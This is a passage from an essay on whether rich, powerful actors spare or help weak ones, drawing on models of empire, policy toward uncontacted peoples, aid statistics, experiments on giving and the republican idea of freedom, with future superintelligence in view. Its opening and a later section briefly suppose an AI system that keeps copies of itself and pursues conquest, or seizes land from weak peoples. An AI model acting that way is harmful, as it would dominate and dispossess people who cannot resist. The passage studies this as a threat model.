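The weak state could also use cheap drones or engineered diseases to kill civilians in the strong state, even if the strong state sent no soldiers abroad. Some risk would then remain, and Corneo's prediction would still hold, unless the strong state responded by policing the weak one more closely. An AI system that was itself the strong actor might have nothing comparable to lose. It could keep copies of itself in many places, so losing to a weak enemy would not kill it, and growing richer would give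 it no reason of this kind to abandon conquest.

### Rulers who take pride in empire

History does not support the prediction that empires end peacefully. Corneo observes that rivals, civil wars or rebellious colonies ended most empires, and that dominant states rarely if ever voluntarily stopped extracting tribute. But rebellions often failed. Athens crushed Naxos, Samos and Melos. The Irish war of 1641–1653 killed more than 200,000 people, and by some estimates the Indian rebellion of 1857 killed 800,000 Indians.

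Conquest may continue for longer as states grow richer because the people who decide on war take most of the profit and run less of the risk. This only delays the point at which they would stop, because it changes the sizes of the tribute and the risk but not how growth affects them. Suppose the rulers in the example received ten times as much tribute as ordinary people, enough to double their consumption, and ran a tenth of the risk. They would give up the empire after about 630 years instead of 425.

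This depends on rulers facing at least some risk. A ruler certain to survive every war he started would never have this kind of reason to stop, and many heads of state have come close to that position. Corneo's claim that bias only delays peace is therefore less secure than it looks, even in his basic model.

His own explanation is that rulers fear for their identity as well as their lives. In the extended model, each member of the ruling elite attaches some symbolic value to empire and some to peace, with the two adding up to 1, and the ruler gets satisfaction from acting on these values. Parents choose the values that will make their children happiest, but cannot instill beliefs too different from their own.

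If a ruling family values only empire and its children can move at most halfway toward peace, an heir can be fully proud of continuing the empire but only half as proud of ending it. An heir who ends it therefore loses about half of the satisfaction that a clear conscience brings. Neither this loss nor the loss from the risk of death shrinks as the family gets richer, so if the loss of pride is larger than the loss from the risk of death, the empire never ends.

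Corneo gives two numerical examples in which the first rulers have pacifist parents and take up empire only for the money. Income doubles every generation, and tribute adds 4% to it. In each generation, demanding tribute carries a one-in-ten chance of a lost war, which would kill 1% of the people concerned. The examples differ only in how much people value being alive. The table gives the smallest tribute that would make empire worthwhile to each generation of rulers.

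| Generation of rulers | Life valued less highly | Life valued ten times more highly |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6% of income | 1.6% of income |
| Second | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Third | none, and would accept a loss of 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Fourth | none, and would accept a loss of 3.7% | 4.3%, so it gives up the empire |

In the first case, the great-grandchildren of pacifists would go on demanding tribute even if it cost them money. In the second, the elite becomes just as proud of the empire, but the value of life grows to match that pride. Corneo links the first case to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1919 that many peoples acquired warlike habits when they needed them to survive and kept them after the need had passed. His examples included the early Arab conquests, which began as a way of life suited to mounted nomads and, in his view, became expansion for its own sake.

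The ending depends heavily on the assumption that pride stays equally valuable however rich the rulers become, while the pleasure of consumption fades. Given that assumption, it is hardly surprising that pride wins if it is strong enough. Corneo illustrates the argument with historical examples but does not test it, and it is hard to measure how much a ruling class values its self-image. But the assumption is at least plausible, and it matches the problem Drexler left open when he admitted that abundance does not satisfy a desire for power over others.

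The same mechanism can protect the weak. An elite raised to be proud of restraint would lose self-respect by starting an empire, so only a larger tribute would tempt it. If children could adopt any values, they would take pride in whatever served their interests, and the empire would end when the simpler model predicts. A society whose beliefs can change quickly is therefore less likely to keep an empire that is no longer profitable.

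Ordinary people in the strong state have little reason to push for an end to the empire. They would be better off without it in the long run, but only by about their risk of dying for it, which is 0.1% per generation in Corneo's examples and 0.001% a year in the example with a 425-year wait. Almost all the harm falls on the weak states. Opposition grows only if citizens come to feel ashamed of what their government does to foreigners, and Corneo suggests that the American movement against the Vietnam War, which began in 1965, may be such a case. In the terms used earlier, this opposition comes from the public's *k* rather than its own interests.

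### What states have done since 1945

Since 1945, strong states have rarely annexed whole countries permanently. Iraq held Kuwait for seven months. Indonesia occupied East Timor from 1975 to 1999 and left after its people voted for independence. North Vietnam did absorb South Vietnam, but as part of a war over who should govern a single nation. But states have continued to seize islands, border districts and provinces, and to overthrow or control other governments without annexing their countries.

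Growth is only one possible reason for the decline of conquest. Nuclear weapons made wars between great powers far more dangerous, the United States protected many small countries, and the UN Charter prohibited conquest. These changes came at about the same time as the fastest growth in history, so the effects are very hard to separate. The economic explanations would be best supported if richer states had stopped conquering first, but the recent record only partly shows this.

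Several states that have recently used force against their neighbours or made claims on them are poor or middle-income, and some of the land they want contains minerals or oil. In December 2023 Venezuela held a referendum on its claim to Essequibo, which makes up about two thirds of Guyana and lies beside large offshore oil fields. In January 2025 the M23 rebels took Goma, in a part of the Democratic Republic of Congo with coltan and gold. UN investigators say that Rwanda backs the rebels, which Rwanda denies. Soldiers are cheap for such actors, and resources make up a large part of their potential income.

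Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is harder to explain as a search for profit. By the most cautious counts, Russia had lost more than 100,000 soldiers by the middle of 2025, or about 20 deaths a year for every 100,000 Russians, which is twenty times the risk in the example. If Russians valued a life at 200 years' consumption, tribute would have to add about 4% to everyone's consumption each year just to offset these deaths. Instead, the government was spending around 7% of the country's output on its military.

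President Vladimir Putin published a long essay in 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which fits Corneo's idea of an elite defending its identity. Corneo says only that some commentators see the war as a rebellion against an imperial power. Two other explanations fit about as well. Russia's leaders said they feared NATO's expansion, and they seem to have expected to win within days. A government can start a war it would never have started had it known the death toll, and then find it humiliating to stop.

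The United States is a more serious difficulty for the view that rich states lose interest in other people's territory. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to gain Greenland or the Panama Canal. A year later he said he would not use force to take Greenland, but he still wanted it. These claims did not lead to conquest, so they do not refute Coe and Markowitz, who predict only that conquest would not be profitable. But they show that the leader of a very productive country can want territory anyway.

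In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States reported no American deaths. Trump said the United States would run the country for a time and American companies would develop its oil. The raid involved no long, expensive occupation and hardly any risk to American lives, so it avoided both of the deterrents that the economic explanations rely on. A rich state may therefore stop conquering weak states but still find it worthwhile to dictate to them.

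Strong states have also agreed to give up territory in recent years. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, to Mauritius. Britain would lease back the largest island, Diego Garcia, which has a British and American military base, for 99 years at an average of about £100 million a year. For a country of Britain's wealth, paying rent would be easier than defending a disputed claim in international courts. But the Chagossians, whom Britain had expelled around 1970 to make room for the base, were not a party to the treaty.

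## How the rich and the powerful treat people they could ignore

Britain expelled the Chagossians because it wanted their island. Most weak peoples are less directly in the way of the strong, who can often choose whether to think about them. What the strong choose is better evidence of whether they care than the decline of conquest, which may only mean that conquest was no longer profitable.

### Peoples who refuse contact

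At least 196 Indigenous peoples or groups in ten countries avoid lasting contact with outsiders, according to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by the charity Survival International, which campaigns for them. Brazil has 124 of them. Most know that other societies exist and own a few metal tools, and many have kept away since outsiders killed or infected their relatives.

For decades the Brazilian state sought out isolated Indigenous groups. FUNAI, its agency for Indigenous affairs, sent "attraction fronts" to draw them out of the forest so that highways and dams could be built. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups* reports that the Panará, whom officials contacted in 1973 to make way for a highway, fell from 400 people to 87, the Cinta Larga from about 5,000 to at most 1,000, and the Waimiri Atroari from about 3,000 to 500. Disease caused many of the deaths. Sydney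 Possuelo, who led such contacts for FUNAI, recalled in an article from the Pulitzer Center that the flu virus "was like a suicide bomber", and that 50% to 90% of some groups died.

In June 1987 Possuelo brought FUNAI's contact specialists together. They decided that the agency should stop contacting isolated groups to clear the way for construction, and should contact them only if the groups were in danger. New teams would guard the surrounding land. Survival International says that no country had adopted a no-contact policy before. Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador have since adopted similar policies.

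Wealth doesn't explain the change, since Brazil was so short of dollars in 1987 that it suspended interest payments to foreign banks. The policy came from officials who had met isolated people and then watched them die. The year before, anthropologists, missionaries and Indigenous leaders had met to criticise FUNAI's plan to attract the last isolated groups. These officials and critics had learned that the harm, *H* in the earlier accounting, was much larger than the government assumed. They may have cared no more about the forest peoples than before.

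The main thing Brazil gives up by leaving the isolated groups alone is land. Eighty-eight of the groups live in 75 million hectares of forest, nearly 9% of the country, that the state recognises at least partly as Indigenous land. Most of them live alongside other Indigenous peoples, who would have a claim to much of it anyway. By early 2022 mining companies had filed more than 3,600 requests to mine in Amazonian territories where isolated groups live. It is harder to say that India gives anything up by leaving North Sentinel Island alone.

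Protecting these groups is also dangerous. In 2020 an isolated group's arrow killed Rieli Franciscato, a FUNAI official who had spent much of his career protecting such people. In 2022 an illegal fisherman confessed to killing Bruno Pereira, who had once run the agency's work with isolated peoples.

In 2007 some Brazilians told Scientific American that the policy burdened taxpayers and only postponed the inevitable. Márcio Santilli, a former president of FUNAI, replied that gaining time was essential to softening the effects of contact. In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that small isolated groups would probably die out if left alone, and that well-prepared medical teams should contact them first. FUNAI's answer, quoted by the journalist Jo Griffin, was that "there is never absolute control in contact situations".

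### Who breaks the rule

The Brazilian state has only partly kept its own rule. It often takes decades to recognise land, and 36 isolated groups live in places with no protection as Indigenous territory. FUNAI confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva existed, and in early 2025 it was still promising to mark out their land by the end of the year. Survival International accuses officials in Jair Bolsonaro's government of conspiring to hide evidence of people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could use the land.

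Most of the dangers that the survey lists come from other people, however.

| Threat | Share of the 196 peoples and groups |
|---|---|
| Any industry seeking profit | 96% |
| Logging | nearly 65% |
| Mining | more than 40% |
| Drug gangs | more than 30% |
| Agribusiness | more than 20% |
| Government-backed infrastructure | at least 19% (38 groups) |
| Missionaries | more than one in six |

Survival International also estimates that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nothing changes. This is a campaigning organisation's judgement, not the output of a tested model. The threat figures count planned roads as well as armed gangs, and the same group can appear in several rows. But doubtful groups probably don't inflate the figures, because the researchers required at least two well-tested first-hand accounts or government-verified evidence. They also left some groups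 out of the threat figures because the places where they live, such as parts of the Colombian Amazon, were too dangerous to study. The count rose from an estimated 70 peoples in 2000 to 196 because records improved, not because the population grew.

Both governments and criminals intrude on Indigenous peoples. In much of the Brazilian Amazon, the government is restrained but criminals are not, and illegal mining on Indigenous land is common. In Peru, the government recognised a reserve for the Mashco Piro in 2002 that excluded much of their territory, and licensed companies to log the land it left out. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, witnesses said that police guarding a logging company shot dead an isolated Hongana Manyawa man in 2023. A government can also let others do what it has promised not to do if it doesn't pay for enough guards. At the end of the 1990s, the European Union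 was helping to pay for protection in Brazil's Javari valley.

The consequences fall on people who cannot tell an official from an outlaw. In 2024, fire burned almost 70% of Arariboia, a territory in the Brazilian state of Maranhão where isolated Awá live. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reported that about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people in the state, on 16 November 2026. Local Indigenous people and activists feared for their safety.

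### What protects the Sentinelese

India adopted a similar policy after its attempts at friendly contact failed. From the 1960s its officials left gifts on the beaches of North Sentinel Island. The islanders sometimes took the coconuts, but in 1974 they speared a doll and a live pig that one party had left, and shot a filmmaker in the thigh with an arrow. Survival International says its campaign helped end these visits. It could point to what had happened nearby to the Great Andamanese. In 1970 the government moved the 19 surviving members of their ten tribes to a small island of their own, where they continued to suffer from malnutrition, depression and alcoholism.

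The anthropologist Anstice Justin remembers the visits more fondly. He went to North Sentinel more than 30 times between 1986 and 2004, though other accounts say the missions ended earlier. In an interview in Boursorama's *Inde* (2026), he argued that isolation could no longer last, because people now compete to be the first to land, and that organised contact is the only way to protect the islanders. Justin comes from another of the archipelago's peoples, according to Adevărul's *Avertismentul antropologului care a contactat un trib izolat din India*, and says he saw no sign of hostility.

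India bans outsiders from coming within five kilometres of the island, but it cannot keep everyone away. In 2006 the islanders killed two illegal fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. In April 2025 Mykhailo Polyakov, an American who hoped to become famous on YouTube, landed and left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink on the beach. He spent 25 days in prison, paid a fine of 15,000 rupees (about €150) and was deported. Police intercepted two more fishermen in February 2026, and the police chief expects more publicity seekers. One visitor with influenza could kill most of the population.

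The policy is also easier to change than it looks. Anthropologists drafted a policy document on the Sentinelese, but one of them told The Hindu that only the islands' administration can make it official. The Shompen of Great Nicobar have had an official policy since 2015, with a specific warning against a major port project, but the government went ahead with the port anyway. Manish Chandi, the researcher who found no Shompen family in favour of settlers, says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that misinformed welfare programmes have also made the islands' peoples less self-sufficient.

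These cases help us think about larger gaps in power because the gap here is already about as large as it can be. Fifty people with bows could not stop the Indian army, so a richer India would be no freer to take their island than it is now. The cases also make the strong look better than they should, because the peoples who remain isolated tend to live on land that outsiders have had the least use for. The Panará, who had a highway planned through their land, are no longer isolated.

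Unlike Brazil, a superintelligence or a government with machine police could enforce its own rules, even against loggers. If it wanted isolated peoples left alone, this would help them greatly, since most of the threats in the table come from people whom governments fail to control. But if it wanted their land, no sympathetic official or overstretched police force would slow it down.

### Aid from rich states to poor ones

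Leaving people alone sometimes takes little more than patrols, but helping them takes money. Governments report their aid to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which records grants and the gift element of cheap loans as a share of national income. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of 0.7%.

The donors have never met it as a group. They gave about 0.5% of their income in the early 1960s, about a third of 1% through most of the 1970s and 1980s, and a low of about 0.22% around 2000. The share recovered to 0.37% by 2023, but the OECD (2026) reports that it fell to 0.34% in 2024 and 0.26% in 2025. Average income in the donor countries has more than tripled since 1960, so each citizen still gives perhaps 70% more than in 1960, after inflation, though about half as large a share of income.

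Aid fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest fall on record, and 26 of the 34 donors cut theirs. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three quarters of the fall. Germany became the largest donor for the first time. Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden were the only countries above the 0.7% target. These figures are preliminary, and the OECD will publish the final ones in December 2026.

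The donors were not getting poorer at the time, as the OECD's own comparison makes clear.

| Year | Growth of donors' output | Change in aid, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | -4.1% | +4.0% |
| 2021 | +6.3% | +8.1% |
| 2022 | +3.3% | +16.8% |
| 2023 | +1.8% | +1.0% |
| 2024 | +1.8% | -6.1% |
| 2025 | +1.7% | -23.1% |

Over the six years, output rose by about 11% and aid fell by about 4%. Aid rose during the pandemic recession, the worst in decades, and fell sharply during ordinary growth. Crises and politics evidently affected aid much more than donors' ability to pay did. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

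Much of the money also goes to places that matter to the donors. Donors sent Ukraine $44.9 billion in 2025, including money they gave through the European Union. That was more than the $28.1 billion they gave directly to all of the least developed countries. Another $23 billion, or 13% of all aid, paid for refugees inside the donor countries. Little of this money goes to people the donors could easily ignore, though some of it is generous, and helping Ukraine defend itself is a reasonable use of money.

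Economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar studied donors' motives by looking at which countries receive aid. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), they found that former colonies and political allies received far more than their poverty or policies would predict. A badly run dictatorship could get more from its former colonial ruler than an equally poor, better-governed country that had never been a colony of that donor. Nordic donors were an exception, responding more to poverty and good government. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite this research when they argue that sharing technology can be better than sending money, because aid comes with conditions and distortions.

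*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), provides clearer evidence. Ten countries at a time hold temporary two-year seats on the UN Security Council. Taking a seat does not change how poor a country is, but it makes the country's vote valuable. American aid rose by 59% on average while a country was a member, and the increase was larger in years when the council had important business. Once the country left, its aid returned to the earlier level. This kind of help comes from incentive, the *R* of the earlier accounting, and it stops when the weaker party has nothing to offer in return.

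Self-interest can't fully explain foreign aid. In *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993), the political scientist David Lumsdaine pointed out that the countries most generous abroad tended to have strong welfare states at home, and that small countries with few strategic interests gave the largest shares of their income, as Norway and Luxembourg still do. The record therefore fits a mixture of motives that varies by country, with real concern as a modest part.

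Even modest concern can do a lot of good. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Lancet* that the American aid cuts, if they last, could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes nobody else fills the gap, so the true number could be much lower. By the OECD's figures, the cuts saved the United States only about $38 billion, or roughly an eighth of one percent of its national income.

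This supports Bostrom and colleagues' claim that a tiny share from the very rich could be enough. If donors became a thousand times richer and still gave 0.26%, their aid would come to more than $20,000 a year for every person now alive. But the same record gives less reason to hope that the share would hold, because it halved while incomes tripled. The share can also change quickly, as it did within months under one new American administration.

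### Wealth and power in experiments

Experiments with individuals can show better than aid figures whether wealth itself makes people less kind, but very rich people seldom take part in them. For *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited Dutch bank clients with at least €1 million in their accounts and let each decide how to divide €100 with somebody else. The millionaires gave people with low incomes around €70 on average. In Christoph Engel's 2011 review of such dictator games, ordinary participants gave about 28%.

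The millionaires gave less when the recipient could reject a low offer and leave both with nothing than when the recipient had no power at all. Fear of punishment therefore does not explain their generosity. This is encouraging for the weak, but €100 is only 0.01% of €1 million, so the experiment tests whether the rich will give when it makes almost no difference to them.

A rough calculation suggests that we can infer little from the experiment about larger sums. Under logarithmic utility, a euro is worth 50 times as much to someone with €20,000 as to someone with €1 million. A millionaire who gives the whole €100 therefore seems to value the other person's welfare at no less than a fiftieth of his own. But a millionaire who cared that much about every poor stranger would have been giving money away long before the experiment, and would keep giving until he was much less rich. Few millionaires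 do this. It seems to matter a great deal that they were asked, about one particular person, and with money they had just received, and nobody may be in a position to ask a superintelligence.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided some of these problems by not telling people they were in an experiment. For *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment* (2021), they put envelopes addressed to someone else through the doors of rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Some envelopes visibly contained banknotes, and others visibly contained a bank transfer card that was useless to the finder. Rich households were substantially more likely to send the envelopes on.

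In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the rich behaved better because good behaviour was easier for them. After allowing for the stresses of poverty, and for a banknote being worth more to a poor household, they found no difference in how much rich and poor cared about others. If so, growth would make people more able to be kind without making them care more, as in the example of the actor who became ten times richer.

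Research since 2012 has mostly failed to support the idea that the rich are meaner. That year, Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians, and that people who felt upper-class took more sweets meant for children. But Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) found in large surveys from several countries that people of higher social class gave and volunteered more. Angelos Stamos and colleagues (2020) twice tried to repeat an earlier Piff experiment, with plans registered in advance, and could not reproduce its result. A 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin* by Junhui Wu and colleagues, covering more than two million people in 60 societies, found that higher-class people tended to be slightly more helpful. The correlation was about 0.07, too weak to predict what any one rich person would do.

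Rich people may also have different ideas about fairness. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2023) let Americans redistribute earnings between two strangers, with none of their own money at stake. Participants from the richest 5% accepted more inequality than the rest, especially those who had made their own money. Someone with these views might give €70 to a poor stranger and still vote against the tax that would pay for her pension.

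Power seems to do more damage than wealth. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put people in charge of small groups and let them set everybody's pay, including their own. Leaders could choose a division that helped the group, or one that shrank the total but left themselves with more. In a study of 478 people, leaders took the corrupt option more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but power corrupted them too.

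Leaders of larger groups may also have had more to take, so the result could reflect a larger gain *G* rather than a smaller concern *k*. This makes little difference to the weak party, since progress would increase both the gain and the power. The experiment used groups of only a handful of members, and other teams do not appear to have repeated it directly, so it is weak evidence about anyone who would rule millions. The finding that testosterone made powerful leaders even more corrupt is not evidence about machines.

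John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested what happens when players can take as well as give. He gave American students $5 more than their partners. When they could only give or keep, about 70% gave something. When they could also take $1 from their partner, only about 35% gave anything, and when they could take $5, about 10% did. Much of the generosity in ordinary dictator games seems to come from not wanting to choose the worst available option. A strong actor facing a weak one can always take, so its options are more like those in List's last version, and progress adds to them.

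### What the very rich give away

Americans have given about 2% of their income to charity since the 1970s, while income per person has more than doubled. *Forbes* scores the 400 richest Americans on the share of their fortune they have paid out to charity over their lives. In recent years, most of them had given less than 5%, and only around ten had given more than 20%.

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of great fortunes, reviewed the original American signers. It found that the combined wealth of the 32 who were still billionaires had nearly quadrupled, before adjusting for inflation. It counted only one living couple,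 Laura and John Arnold, as having fulfilled the pledge.

This can happen without bad faith. A fortune that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years. If its owner gives away 3% of it every year, far more than most do, it still doubles in about 18. To become less rich, the owner has to give faster than the money grows, and that takes staff, plans and a willingness to make mistakes. MacKenzie Scott has given away more than $26 billion since 2019 and is still worth tens of billions, because the value of her Amazon shares kept rising. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away $8 billion and kept about $2 million, but he began in the 1980s and took almost forty years.

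If AI made fortunes grow by 30% a year, a person who gave at today's fastest rates would still get richer every year, even while giving away huge sums.

### Promises about wealth from AI

The best time to secure a share of a fortune may be before anyone owns it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. They measured profits as a share of the world's total output and gave an example schedule that works like income tax.

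| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated from this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

World output is now around $120 trillion, so a company earning $100 billion a year would owe nothing. One that earned $6 trillion, or 5% of world output, would owe about $970 billion, roughly 16% of its profits and nearly $120 for everyone alive. The proposal, which turns the insurance argument of Bostrom and colleagues into a contract, is clever because the promise costs a company almost nothing when it is made. Few shareholders expect to own a company that earns more than any in history, and any who did own one would still keep most of the money.

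The clause also shares that argument's weakness. A company would be asked to pay only after it had become richer than most governments, and a court would then have to make it pay. The company might also move its profits to an affiliate that never signed. No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause by 2026, although a newer organisation, the Windfall Trust, is working on how such money could reach people.

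OpenAI came closest by capping investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the rest would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced it would replace the caps with ordinary shares, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California let the change go ahead that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received about 26% of the company, plus the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation said it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

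Whether the public loses by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old limits had allowed investors and staff $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have been left with $200 billion under the old arrangement, while 26% of the shares would be worth $312 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $9 trillion under the old arrangement and would have $2.6 trillion under the new one, before counting any extra shares or dilution from new investors. The cap was designed for a future in which AI makes one company extremely rich, and it would have been worth most to the nonprofit in that case. OpenAI gave up the cap when investors began to take that future seriously.

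Founders can pledge their wealth without involving shareholders, because they are giving away their own money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Anthropic's founders have gone further by pledging 80% of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match them. Most of this wealth is still in company shares, so the pledges remain mostly unfulfilled.

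There is reason to take these pledges more seriously than most. Some of Anthropic's founders were giving to charity long before they were rich, and people who have publicly announced a figure may be embarrassed to miss it. But the donors will decide which causes receive the money and when, and nobody who hopes to benefit could sue for it.

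## Whether people who are spared or helped can follow their own path

People who depend on a promise they cannot enforce may live very well. The Sentinelese, for example, live as they please as long as India keeps to its policy of leaving them alone. Whether that is good enough depends on what the strong owe the weak. If they owe only survival and comfort, a kind enough ruler could provide both. If they also owe the weak control over their own lives, kindness may not be enough, and some kinds of help could make things worse.

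### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has developed an idea of freedom based on that of ancient Rome. He told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought having a master made a person unfree, even if the master was gentle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the usual example of a master who has a legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, these slaves would be fairly free, and one who learned to please his master would become freer. Pettit rejects both conclusions because the master could start whipping them at any time.

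He defines his terms more exactly in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her talk. In Pettit's view, she speaks only by permission. She would be free if something reliably stopped the employer, such as a law against firing people for their opinions.

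Pettit thinks people have enough protection, even if it isn't complete, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. Social pressure can sometimes restrain the rich as effectively as a law.

Pettit thinks people can lack freedom without knowing it, so India dominates the Sentinelese in this sense even if they have never heard of its army. His critic Niko Kolodny objects more to one person ranking below another, which requires that the two deal with each other and notice the difference in rank. By that standard, a distant state that stays away does the islanders little wrong.

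In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's idea to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that pets with kind owners are still pets. People would have reason to flatter the machine, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but he doubts they could overthrow a superintelligence.

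Luck (2024) answers in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same argument would give people reason to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God would have even more power over them. Yet many people who value freedom hope that God does exist. Freedom from a master may therefore be one good among several, and someone might reasonably give up some of it to end disease. The comparison is less reassuring about machines, because Luck's God is good by definition, while people would have to build a good machine and could wrongly believe they had succeeded.

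### Freedom as the absence of interference

Many philosophers still hold that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, but deny that this makes a kind master's slaves free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that the slaves are unfree because the master would probably interfere if they stopped being submissive. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, thinks the argument doesn't need probabilities. A prison wall restricts a prisoner even while he sits still, and a ban on white houses restricts a homeowner before anyone enforces it. Slavery likewise restricts slaves' choices all the time, even when the master is kind.

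The table applies these views to three cases.

| Case | Actual interference, broadly understood | Probable interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves of a kindly master | Unfree, because slavery already closes off choices | Unfree, because disobedience would probably bring punishment | Unfree |
| The Sentinelese | Free, while India prevents them from doing nothing they might choose | Mostly free, while the policy looks stable | Unfree, because India could change its mind |
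| Citizens under laws they can contest | Less free to do what the laws forbid, but perhaps freer overall | Less free, unless the laws prevent worse interference | Free |

The views differ most about the Sentinelese. A reliable and indulgent power could satisfy the first two views but not the third, Pettit's. In an example from the encyclopedia that supports Pettit, an empire governs a colony so lazily that it hardly interferes. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes many more laws than the empire did. Most people would still say that the colonists had become freer.

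Non-domination is not all that matters, because a community could control its own rules and use them to regulate every detail of life. Few people would want to live there. The weak need both room to act and some control over whether they keep it. The comfortable public without a political voice that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours would have only room to act.

### Help that people did not ask for

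John Stuart Mill defended both individual liberty and empire. In his 1859 essay "A Few Words on Non-Intervention", he argued that outsiders should not usually free a people from its own rulers, because a people that had not fought for its freedom would not keep it. He applied this only to nations he considered civilised. He thought other nations could not be relied on to return good treatment and would probably benefit from conquest, as he believed Gaul had benefited from Roman conquest.

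Mill was defending his former employer, the East India Company, where he had worked for 35 years, but one of his arguments is hard to dismiss. Britain had annexed the Indian kingdom of Awadh in 1856, after protecting its kings with British troops for decades. Mill pointed out that the troops had kept the people from revolting, their usual remedy for bad government, and thought this made Britain responsible for the misrule. When a strong power has propped up a local ruler, simply withdrawing doesn't count as leaving the people alone.

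The economic evidence is mixed on whether empires improved the lives of the people they ruled. James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote (2009) compared islands around the world and found that those that had been European colonies for a century longer were about 40% richer. But that is the income of the people who live there now. On many Caribbean islands, most of the original inhabitants died, so they never received the benefit.

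India's experience is worse for Mill's case. After nearly two centuries of British rule, only about one Indian in six could read, and life expectancy was around 32. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and three million people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that independent India, though still very poor, had no famine on that scale, and he credited elections and a free press. If he is right, Indians got better help from a government they could vote out than from a colonial government that claimed to be improving them.

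The case for help is stronger when it means medicine. In 1996 villagers in the Andaman Islands found a teenager named Enmei with a broken leg. He belonged to the Jarawa, a people who had attacked outsiders for generations. Doctors treated him for several months and sent him home. In 1997 Jarawa groups began to come out of the forest unarmed. When measles spread among them in 1999, doctors treated many of them. The Jarawa survived, but tourists drove through their reserve to look at them, and in 2012 a newspaper published video of Jarawa women dancing for food.

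Anthropologists who want medical teams to contact isolated groups have a strong argument that it would save lives. Suppose that contact would kill ten people in a group of 100, even with good doctors, and that medicine would then save one life a year. After more than ten years, contact would have saved more lives than it took. But the people who died would not be the ones who were saved, and the calculation leaves out land, independence and everything else the group might lose. Its members are entitled to decide whether the benefits are worth these losses, yet they cannot decline a vaccine they have never heard of, and explaining it to them in person could start an epidemic. Under no-contact policies, outsiders avoid this by waiting for people to come out on their own, as the Jarawa did. This seems the best available rule, although some people will die of curable diseases while outsiders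 wait.

### What it takes to say no

Most people who decline advanced technology will know that it exists. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei worries that the people least able to make good decisions might refuse the technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further behind, and become an underclass. He doesn't think it is ethical to coerce them, and hopes that better public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, will persuade them. He also notes that people tend to complain about new technology and then adopt it, at least when each person decides alone. The technologies that societies hold back, such as nuclear power, are usually subject to collective decisions.

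This is a decent position, but it treats refusal mainly as a mistake. Some people may understand a technology and still prefer to live without it. An AI that could explain science well enough to change their minds might also be able to manipulate them, which Pettit would count as interference.

The Amish, about 400,000 people in Christian farming communities in North America, limit their use of modern technology. To live this way, they rely on land they own and on legal exceptions. The US government exempts many of them from its pension system and lets them end their children's schooling early. They also rely on other people to defend them, because they refuse military service.

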